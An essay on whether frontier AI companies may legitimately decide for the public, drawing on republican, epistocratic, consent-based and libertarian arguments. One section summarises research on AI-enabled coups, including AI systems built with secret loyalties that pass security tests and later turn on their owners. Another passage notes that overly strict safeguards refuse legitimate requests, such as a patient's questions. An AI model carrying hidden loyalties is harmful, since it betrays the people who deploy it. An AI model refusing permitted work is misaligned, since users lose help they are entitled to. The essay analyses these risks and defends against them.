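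Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes many leaders of frontier labs as thoughtful and serious, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He faults Anthropic less for its decision than for assuming it was entitled to make it. He wants a well-funded public research commons that would give scientists another route to the frontier. His criticism is fair when applied to the hidden safeguard, but a supplier has to make some decisions about what its product will do, and a company that placed no limits on Fable 5 would also have been deciding for everyone.

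### Does only the likelihood of interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who have written on how to measure freedom, doubt that the idea of domination adds anything to the ordinary idea of being prevented from acting. Kramer imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily become their tyrant but doesn't want to and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks that if there is almost no chance the giant will interfere, his neighbours are as free as they would be without him.

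Pettit has replied that if only the likelihood of interference mattered, slaves could free themselves by flattering their masters. Carter and Kramer have a good answer. A slave who must flatter to stay safe cannot both speak plainly and go unpunished, and on their theory, losing such a combination of actions is a loss of freedom. So they can explain much of what is wrong with living under a kindly master without saying that mere power makes people unfree.

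In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes two reasons for concern. The first applies to anything bad that might happen, including someone gaining power over us, and is proportional to its probability. The second applies when an agent already has that power, and it does not disappear as interference becomes less likely. "Possible for" someone to interfere describes a capacity that an agent has now, whereas "possible that" someone might interfere describes only what could happen.

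Readers who feel no unease about the giant will not find this decisive. The choice between the two views matters for AI companies mainly because it changes what counts as a remedy. On Carter and Kramer's view, a company can answer the complaint by behaving so reliably that interference becomes very unlikely, whereas on Pettit's it has to give up some of its discretion. But the companies do not yet meet even Carter and Kramer's standard, since Anthropic deliberately interfered without telling the users concerned and stopped only after a public outcry.

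### Could anyone ever be free of domination?

Thomas Simpson raises a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Even if the state protects you from a powerful neighbour, a large enough group of citizens could overwhelm or take over the state and then do what they liked to you. Such a group could always form, so if the mere ability to interfere is domination, everybody is always dominated and no institution can prevent it. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, makes a similar argument in *The Pecking Order* (2023).

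Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in 2019 that a group that has not formed cannot dominate anyone. Pettit gives the example of walking into a café full of hostile racists. If each of them knows that the rest would back him in telling you to leave, the group dominates you. If they do not know this, no group has power over you yet, but there is a risk that one will form. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an outside obstacle and that the racists would probably find out. Pettit accepts that they might, but says this makes domination likely rather than actual. The reply saves the theory, but it makes your freedom depend on what hostile people happen to know about each other.

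Simpson's objection concerns unorganised groups that might one day act together, so it does little to defend a frontier AI company, which already has plans and managers who know what it can do. The objection matters more for relations between companies. Two rivals that could shut a customer out by working together do not jointly dominate that customer until they are able to act as one. A merger of the leading labs, which Altman reportedly discussed with his staff, would make them a single agent.

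Kolodny would replace the complaint of domination with one of subordination, of ranking as another person's inferior. On Pettit's reading of him, a powerful person can end subordination by neither using the power nor endorsing it. Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, would then have no complaint if her husband were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted his legal power. Pettit considers this a weakness of Kolodny's view. On this reading, Kolodny gives good intentions more weight than Pettit would, but not enough to excuse an AI executive who regrets his power and keeps using it. In that case, Kolodny would look for conditions that make the use of power less objectionable, such as accountability, equal influence over decisions, and an easy way to leave.

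### Users who can leave and bystanders who cannot

Ease of exit matters here because most users of an AI model can switch to another. Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), argues from republican premises that competition and the freedom to leave can restrain power at least as well as a right to be heard. Reported demand among Anthropic's customers gives his argument some support. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. Anthropic had just announced 85% fewer interruptions for medical and biology questions. But it had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve, so the threat of losing customers was probably not the only cause of the reduction.

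Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters and can switch to another in an afternoon is hardly dominated. A business that has built its product around one model may need months to switch, and has reason to defer to its supplier until then. Even a customer who is free to leave cannot respond to a restriction they don't know about, which is why the hidden safeguard was worse than the visible one. Switching also doesn't help if every supplier has the same rule. Anthropic described its ban on using Claude to build competing models as standard across the industry, so a researcher who objected to it would have had mostly open-weight models to choose from.

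A bystander who has never used AI has no supplier to leave, but could still die in an epidemic that somebody engineered with its help. This is less clearly domination. Pettit defines domination in terms of one agent's power over another's choices, and a company whose model somebody else misuses has not chosen to harm anyone. If the catastrophe were purely an accident, the bystander's complaint would be about danger, and the usual remedies would be safety engineering and compensation.

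But the company does choose how much danger to expose people to. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". It then released the model with safeguards it thought sufficient. The judgement may well have been right, but bystanders had no part in it, even though their safety depended on it. Pettit's theory can cover such cases, because he includes the power to act with "negligent indifference" to people's interests among the asymmetries the law should correct.

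Drivers and dam builders impose risks on strangers too, but few people would say that a motorist dominates strangers. The difference is that the strangers can help change the laws that set speed limits and govern who may build a dam. A frontier AI company becomes more like a dam builder as similar rules come to govern what it may release. Dorothea Gädeke places a similar emphasis in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), arguing that domination is not purely a matter between two parties and that a mugger's momentary advantage is not enough to establish it. The bystander's problem also extends beyond any one release, because under existing arrangements the same few companies will make the next decision.

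### Rules for people who may well be honest

People can complain of domination without accusing anyone. Pettit warns against the "moralistic temptation" to treat every such complaint as an indictment, since the right person to complain to may be a bystander who can fix the problem, usually the state. Amodei could therefore accept the whole argument without admitting to bad faith, and his requests for binding law suggest that he accepts much of it.

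This fits poorly with Hume's advice to plan for knaves. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit warned that rules designed for the worst people can make others behave worse. Honest officials may resent being suspected and stop doing more than the rules require. They also stop earning others' good opinion, because nobody can tell any longer whether they act from principle or from fear of punishment.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar on a small scale in an experiment published in 2000. They had six of ten day-care centres in Haifa start fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fines ended. Parents seem to have felt that they were paying for the extra time instead of imposing on the staff. The result suggests that penalties companies can easily afford might do more harm than having none. It does not show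 that AI regulation would backfire, because a small fine is very different from a power to block a company's model.

John Braithwaite, who had earlier written a book with Pettit on republican criminal justice, offered a solution with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and trust, and escalate only against those who abuse that trust, first to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking a licence. The severe measures make the mild ones effective, because a company that cooperates knows what it is avoiding. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring cases themselves. This would give some of the people affected a share in the control, as Pettit's theory requires.

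For frontier AI, the lower steps might be disclosure and embedded evaluators, and the highest might be a power to stop a company from training or using a model. Escalation works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. A regulator that trusted a company until the company made a serious mistake might get no second chance if that mistake released a pandemic. For the gravest dangers, testing would therefore have to come before release, even for companies with excellent records. Inspectors could still rely on trust when deciding how to treat a company's staff and how to respond to errors the company reports itself.

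## The case that knowing more gives no right to decide for others

Someone who accepts that good motives cannot justify power may still think competence can. The people who build frontier models usually understand them better than legislators or voters do, and an ignorant decision about AI could kill many people. Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy". Few people defend its pure form today, but the argument for it is old and hard to dismiss.

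In Plato's *Republic*, the owner of a ship is strong but knows little about sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They drug the owner, take over the ship, and dismiss anyone who has studied the winds and stars as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians, and the stargazer for the philosopher, who Plato thought should rule. In 1956 the Cambridge philosopher Renford Bambrough objected that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but somebody else normally decides which port to sail to.

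*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) makes a more modest case that doesn't depend on philosopher kings. Brennan imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man because he is Muslim. He argues that no court should enforce their verdicts, even if one happens to be correct. He generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly change their prospects, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Every decision has to meet this standard, so a jury's careful verdicts don't excuse a careless one. Brennan applies the principle to voters and concludes that only citizens who can show some political competence should have the vote.

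Brennan's principle says only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be. An AI company might use it to argue that a legislature which doesn't understand frontier models should not regulate them. But even if every member of Congress failed a test on machine learning, OpenAI would not acquire a right to decide in Congress's place.

Taken literally, the principle covers decisions backed by force, which the companies don't use, but one of Brennan's reasons for it also applies to them: nobody should have to bear undue risk from negligent decision-makers. By that reasoning, a company with an excellent record that rushed a single release would wrong the people it endangered, even if no harm resulted.

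### When it makes sense to defer

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how it could ever be right to subject one's own will to somebody else's. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) defends his answer that authorities are justified by the service they provide. This "service conception" has two main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that a person would act better on the reasons she already has if she tried to follow the authority than if she didn't. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. People must also be able to tell that an authority meets these conditions, or they could not use it to improve their decisions.

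On Raz's account, a legitimate authority's instruction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. A hiker with good grounds to trust a mountain guide, for example, turns back when the guide says so, without reconsidering the weather. But this kind of authority varies by person and subject. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs, though most of her neighbours do.

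A frontier AI company could pass Raz's test on some matters. Suppose it finds a flaw in software that a hospital uses and sends the hospital instructions for fixing it. The hospital already has reason to protect its patients, the company knows more about the flaw, and the hospital would gain little by working out its own repair. A developer's advice not to let an AI agent make payments without human approval could pass for the same reasons. In both cases the company helps people do what they already had reason to do, and those people can check its track record.

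On Raz's account of authority, an AI company would have no legitimate authority over questions that people ought to settle for themselves, such as how to vote or whether to leave a marriage, even if its model gave excellent advice. It would also have a weak claim to authority over people who know as much as its own staff. The researchers affected by Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard were in this position, like Raz's pharmacologist, whose expertise means he may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.

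Release decisions fit Raz's service conception worst. It explains when people should follow directives, but a company that releases a dangerous model gives bystanders no directive to follow; it exposes them to danger. If the benefits go to somebody else, the company can hardly call this a service to the people at risk.

Many philosophers also doubt that good service is enough for political authority. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Other critics think political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide one. Daniel Viehoff raises a different objection in *Authority and Expertise*. If experts have authority because they make up for other people's unreliability, obeying them must not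 bring back much the same problem. It easily could with AI, because someone who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous may be no better at judging which company to believe about it.

### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the better ones. But he denies that this knowledge gives them any right to rule. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

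Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan argued about this in Cato Unbound in 2006. In *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy*, Estlund wrote that political questions are moral as well as technical, and that his "morally wise mother" might govern better than the economists but would still not be entitled to govern. Caplan replied that "because I know best" seemed a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

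But Estlund rests democracy on acceptability rather than numbers. He thinks any justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Requiring everyone's acceptance would give Nazis a veto, so he disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. A mistaken view can still qualify, however. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine can't justify coercing them.

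So under this requirement, even experts who are right have no claim to rule if reasonable people can doubt their expertise, even if those doubts are mistaken. Such doubts are easy to find in AI. Amodei and Mowshowitz both know the subject well, but they disagree about whether good engineering can make superintelligence safe. A person can think Anthropic employs superb engineers and still reasonably deny that they are the best judges of how much danger the world should accept.

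In an earlier essay, *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund examined John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He agreed that education helps people to govern well, but argued that educated people may share other characteristics, such as class or racial prejudice, that cancel out the benefit. He called this the demographic objection. AI developers could similarly overrate the benefits of AI, however well they understand it, because they have chosen to spend their careers building it and many own shares in AI companies. The objection doesn't require proof of such a bias, only that a reasonable person could suspect it.

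Estlund then has to explain why democracy does any better. Fairness alone isn't enough, because tossing a coin between two policies is also fair and takes far less effort. He argues that democratic procedures tend to reach better decisions than chance, and do so in a way that reasonable people can accept. He compares them to jury trials. Unlike a coin toss, a jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because the trial was a serious attempt to find the truth.

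The weak point is the word "qualified", because Estlund offers no full list of which views count. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, finds that the argument doesn't block every form of expert rule. Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement but thinks democracy and epistocracy are both unjust, and prefers epistocracy as the less unjust. These are serious objections to Estlund's defence of voting, but they do little to justify AI companies' power. If Mulligan is right, the requirement also counts against a private company's power, and the company would still need some other basis for that power.

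Lippert-Rasmussen adds his own argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of reasonable objections. Decision-makers may have different options, so someone who chooses less skilfully can still get a better result by having better options. Anthropic may choose its release dates very skilfully, but it can delay only its own models, while a legislature that knows less could delay every developer's.

### Can a crowd know better?

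Some defenders of democracy don't accept that experts know best. Aristotle thought that many people deliberating together could outdo the wisest few, because each contributes something. Estlund points out that this doesn't show everyone should have a vote. The wise could listen to everybody and then decide by themselves, which is roughly what an AI company does when it consults the public.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the idea a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a large majority will almost certainly be wrong. The result also depends on voters making their mistakes independently, and people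 who learn about AI from the same few companies and news reports would tend to make the same mistakes.

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a different argument, based on diversity. They simulated agents looking for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each agent could jump ahead by any of three fixed distances and moved whenever a jump took it to a higher number. When an agent got stuck, the next member of its team took over from there. Teams of ten randomly chosen agents reached slightly higher numbers, on average, than teams of the ten that had done best alone. The best agents tended to make similar jumps and so got stuck in the same places.

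Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect for sufficiently large groups. It assumes that no agent can always find the best answer alone, but that any answer short of the best can be improved by at least one agent. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that these assumptions make the theorem almost trivial. A large enough random group is bound to include every kind of agent the problem needs, whereas the "best" group ends up consisting of many copies of one agent. She thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, but the theorem still depends on its assumptions.

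Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, drew on both lines of work in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue that inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote is likely to be wiser than rule by a few. The mathematics alone can't establish her conclusion, because Condorcet's voters share a standard of correctness and Hong and Page's agents all want the highest number, while citizens disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Brennan notes that most democratic theorists now doubt that such models apply to real elections. For AI, the work on diversity is a better argument for letting very different outside experts examine a model than for putting its release to a vote.

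### What experts can settle about a release

In this invented example, a company has built a model that is exceptionally good at biology. Its experts expect that releasing it now, rather than waiting a year for better safeguards, would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives. They also estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody would use it during that year to start an epidemic that kills two million people. That risk amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, so releasing the model early would save a net 3,000 lives on average.

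Expertise matters a great deal to these estimates. If the chance of an epidemic were 1 in 400, the expected losses would equal the expected gains, and if it were higher, the company should wait even by its own arithmetic. A legislator's hunch is no substitute for careful testing. But the estimates also involve value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

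No estimate can settle whether the world should take the gamble. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million for an individual as broadly acceptable. With eight billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying from the release is about 1 in 4 million, well below that level. But the same guidance treated the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The epidemic is five times as likely as that and would kill 40,000 times as many people. Whether the release looks acceptable depends on whether one judges it by the average number of lives saved or lost, the danger to each person or the size of the worst disaster, and knowing more biology doesn't help anyone choose among these.

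Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. The epidemic might mostly kill people in countries with few hospitals, while the new treatments might go first to patients in rich countries. The company's shareholders would profit from an early release in either case. Someone has to decide whether that distribution is fair, and the company is badly placed to do so because it is one of the parties.

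Altman made a judgement of this kind in October 2026, when he explained how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Overly strict safeguards also do harm, for example when a model refuses to discuss a frightened patient's symptoms, so the judgement itself is not outrageous. Anthropic's greater strictness is also a value judgement, with different winners and losers. But Altman was talking about what the whole world should accept, and he was speaking for a company that sells the product.

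### Risks to people who never agreed to them

Many democratic theorists believe that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This all-affected principle would give people across the world a claim to take part in decisions about releasing AI models. But the principle is too broad as it stands. In Robert Nozick's 1974 example, a woman receives four marriage proposals. Her answer will greatly affect all four men, but they don't get to vote on it. Robert Goodin also pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, so one would have to include anyone a possible decision might affect, which on many questions means nearly everyone.

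A narrower principle survives these objections. The suitors have no claim to marry the woman, but everyone has a strong claim not to be killed. People therefore have a better case for a say in decisions that expose them to grave harm they cannot avoid. That would include decisions about a new model's ability to help somebody make a pathogen, but not about its tone of voice.

The most direct way to respect this claim would be to ask everyone for consent, as a surgeon asks a patient. This is unworkable with eight billion people. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, any one of which would block the release, and small children could not answer. Waiting is not neutral either, because patients who die before a treatment arrives have not consented to the delay.

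Companies cannot claim that people who benefit from AI have thereby agreed to its risks. Estlund rejects John Locke's similar argument about the state, because people can receive benefits without realising that this is supposed to count as consent, and the purpose of consent is to leave the choice to them. He does think that refusing consent sometimes has no moral force. If a plane crashes and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded, the passenger must help even if he never agreed to take orders, because refusing would be wrong. It is much harder to show that people would be wrong to refuse the risk of an epidemic caused by a commercial product.

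The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a substitute for consent in 2003. He thinks it is acceptable to expose people to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. I may drive past your house and you may drive past mine, and we both gain from living in a society with cars. Frontier AI doesn't yet have this reciprocity. A farmer in Malawi shares the risk of an engineered epidemic, but has no comparable power to endanger the companies and no guarantee of sharing in the benefits.

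A fairer system would probably have to give people representation as well as a share of the gains. Elected legislatures could set the maximum risk a release may impose and let experts judge whether a model stays below it, much as some parliaments set an inflation target and leave interest rates to a central bank. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, considers going further, observing that as long as companies own the technology, citizens can only react to their decisions or try to limit them. His alternatives include publicly funded research, prizes for AI systems that meet collectively chosen goals, and citizens' funds that own shares in the companies. He finds the case for collective ownership most convincing if private control becomes concentrated enough to threaten democratic institutions.

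National laws would still give foreigners no say. According to Lovely, when CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several democracies and thought it would take years. Joint governance would still exclude people who live under dictatorships, and most people in the smaller democracies would have little influence on the result.

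### Asking the public

The rules, or "constitutions", that companies write for their models raise the same question. They are full of value judgements, such as when a model should help with something risky or take sides in an argument. Abiri argues that these documents lack a political community behind them. A country's constitution is written in the name of a people, who can argue over it and amend it. The people around the world whom a model's constitution affects did not write it, and they share no institution through which they could change it.

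Abiri proposes having institutions that people already recognise write the most important rules, explaining those rules in terms familiar to each society, and letting people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. He is concerned with perceived legitimacy, so he mainly shows how companies might win acceptance. But a rule written by an elected body also has a better claim to normative legitimacy, because somebody with a mandate has approved it.

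Companies can reply that they could ask the public directly. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used an online tool called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that won broad support among the different groups of voters and turned them into a constitution. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but it put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

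Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Letting amateurs write the principles therefore did not ruin the model, at least when the model was small and the principles were general.

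Anthropic's public consultation did not transfer any power. The company chose the participants' country, the question and the method of turning votes into rules, and it remained free to ignore the result. Lovely repeats the criticism that such exercises amount to "market research". He adds that participants are asked how they would adjust the machine, but never whether anyone should build it. A thousand Americans also cannot speak for users in India or Brazil.

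The follow-up was modest. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to Claude's actual constitution. OpenAI funded ten experiments in "democratic inputs", and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world about its rules, then adopted some of the changes they suggested and rejected others. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In an interview the next month, quoted by Lovely, Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input, but "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow".

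Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, propose a stronger form of participation. They wrote in 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. In their view the board was easy to overrule partly because it lacked legitimacy, and it had barely explained its reasons to anyone. They would make AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot and hear from experts before they deliberate. This would suit questions like the one about the biology model, because experts could testify about the odds and the members could decide what odds to accept. But a company that convenes an assembly can ignore it, whereas a legislature that convenes one could require the company to respond to the assembly's conclusions or obey them.

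### Should AI systems decide because they know more?

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people should eventually let AI systems make important decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argued that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn over" "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, though Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

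Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing all voice in the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In this reply he refused to trade legitimacy for efficiency, and Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He also accused the Axios article of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

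The distinction between governing and doing a task is sound, and it resembles Bambrough's point about the ship. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go and leaves the route to the car. But "life-critical" is a poor guide to which decisions count as governing and which as doing a task. An AI system might be much better than a doctor at predicting which patients will survive on a ventilator, but deciding whether the last ventilator goes to a young patient with a poor chance or an old one with a good chance still takes a value judgement.

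Amodei's argument about efficiency applies to companies as well as machines. If a superintelligent system's better judgement would not entitle it to govern, a company's better judgement about AI doesn't entitle it to govern either. He is reluctant to involve legislatures in Claude's constitution because they are slow, which looks like the same trade he rejected in November. He could reasonably reply that no parliament should have to approve every revision of a long technical document. But a parliament could settle the few most important questions, such as how much risk a model may impose on the public, and leave the company to draft the rest.

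## The case that private hands are safer than the state's, and the case for spreading the power

Leaving the most important questions about AI to a parliament makes sense only if a government is safer to trust than a company, which many people doubt. Some would keep AI in private hands, because a company has no army, courts or police and can lose its power when customers leave. Others distrust companies as well, and would spread the technology so widely that nobody could control it.

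### The right to build and sell

Natural-rights libertarians hold that people own themselves and their property whether or not a government recognises it, and that force is legitimate only to protect those rights. *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, a critical account, traces the view's influence to Ayn Rand, Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick. *Locke, Meet Claude*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, applies similar ideas to AI by treating its development as an extension of people's labour and therefore as their property.

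If this is right, Amodei no more needs to be elected than a novelist does, because Anthropic's engineers sold their labour, its investors risked their own money and its customers chose to pay. His motives don't matter either, just as a person's right to own a house doesn't depend on whether they are generous.

Owning something doesn't include a right to hurt people with it. In Nozick's example, owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, but not in your chest. He found risk harder to deal with in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nobody could drive if every risk of harming someone violated their rights, but everyone would live in fear if people could impose any risk as long as they paid for the damage. He had no formula for how much risk is too much, but he concluded that a community may forbid activities that are too risky and should compensate people whom the ban seriously disadvantages,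 such as someone with epilepsy who may no longer drive.

So a libertarian can oppose the release of a dangerous model, and in one way has more reason to do so than someone who weighs lives saved against lives lost. In the invented example of the biology model, an early release saved more lives on average than it cost. But if people have rights against being endangered, curing some patients does not justify endangering others who never agreed to the risk. The theory offers much less protection to people whom AI harms without violating their rights. A translator may lose her living if her clients all switch to a chatbot, but she had no right to keep them as clients.

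### What competition does to a bad owner

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Road to Serfdom*, defended private ownership by its results, arguing that "to decentralize power is to reduce the absolute amount of power." He thought a planning board that took over the powers of many separate companies would have far more power than they had combined, because nobody could go elsewhere. He also thought a millionaire who employs you has less power over you than the lowest official who can decide how you may live and work.

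Hayek defended the market order without expecting owners to be good. In a lecture that the Foundation for Economic Education republished in 2017 as *Individualism*, he praised it as "a system under which bad men can do least harm" and that does not depend on finding good people to run it. He counted Hume, who advised designing constitutions as if everyone were a knave, among the founders of this tradition.

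Applied to frontier AI, the argument is that customers, investors and rivals will restrain a company whether or not its leaders have scruples. Big technology companies do lose their power. Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, and by 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business. Some AI customers can switch much faster. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to whichever AI model a customer chooses. Google's models had led on OpenRouter for 51 weeks when the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook them in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But people use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so its figures probably overstate how readily other customers switch.

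Leaving can also weaken protest. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though they were losing trade to lorries. His explanation was that the customers most likely to complain had left. If the researchers who objected to Anthropic's hidden safeguard had quietly moved to another model, the company might have taken longer to change it.

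Hayek's argument also depends on there being many owners. He wrote of control "divided among many people acting independently", but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. *Another Road to Serfdom* (2016) objects that he saw only the threat from state power, not the danger in any concentration of power. This is a little unfair, because Hayek thought the state should break up monopolies and warned against organised business as well as organised labour. But his argument is less reassuring when there are few companies. If AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, today's leaders may also be harder to overtake than Nokia was.

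Hayek accepted that competition cannot protect people beyond the owner's land from factory smoke or deforestation, and that authorities have to regulate such things directly.

Some defenders of markets would rather rely on liability, which gives companies a reason to take care by making them pay for any damage. This works for harms that a company can afford. Suppose the epidemic in the biology example killed two million people and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $20 trillion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying them would be an expected cost of $20 billion. But the owners of a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so their expected cost is only $1 billion, and they would expect to gain by releasing the model for a profit of $2 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Requiring companies to pay for the risk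 in advance would put more of the cost back on them, but a public authority would have to set the charge.

### Joining AI to the force of the state

Rulers have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak, delay or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, might then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

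- A head of government or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, so he no longer needs human supporters.
- The head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
- A few senior people in a company or a government keep for themselves AI that outperforms any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

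People who fear the state usually worry that it will replace soldiers with obedient machines, which would be worse than anything a company could do by setting prices. But company leaders could also plot to seize power, because a company that supplies an army's software could gain control of that army.

This is a forecast, and it depends on governments letting AI take over the jobs where a refusal matters most. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one could control all those systems through secret loyalties in one company's models. They also want outsiders to audit models for such loyalties, and AI projects to share their strongest systems with more than one outside party.

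A merger of the leading labs would leave governments with fewer suppliers to choose from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several competing ones. A single project would have no Western rival to race against, though teams inside it might still compete. Pooling computing power might lengthen America's lead over China and give America time to pause at a dangerous moment, but China might respond by pooling its own. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought could not tell whether a merger would help or hurt, either in the race with China or in preventing theft.

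Forethought was more confident that merging rival AI projects into one would concentrate power. Rival projects employ people with the skill and incentive to expose one another's malpractice, and each has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best system to itself, and would work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Its designers could include checks and balances, or let many firms adapt and resell its model. But the project could later abandon these arrangements, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Forethought's best guess was that merging is "probably net bad", though it was very uncertain.

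Having several projects does raise the chance that at least one goes badly wrong. If each of five companies had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 23%. Companies that use similar methods would tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than for one equally careful project. The choice between one project and several therefore depends a good deal on whether one worries more about accidents or about tyranny.

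Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that, if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. A private company in that position would have a state's powers, so the argument that companies are safer than states because they lack those powers would no longer apply to it.

### Giving the technology to everyone

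Supporters of open weights and open science want nobody to have exclusive control. Konwinski argues that this is safer as well as fairer. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks AI's most serious risks are a reason to have more researchers working on them. He also points to the internet, which might have become a closed system run by telecommunications companies. Instead, Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let people build on it without asking permission.

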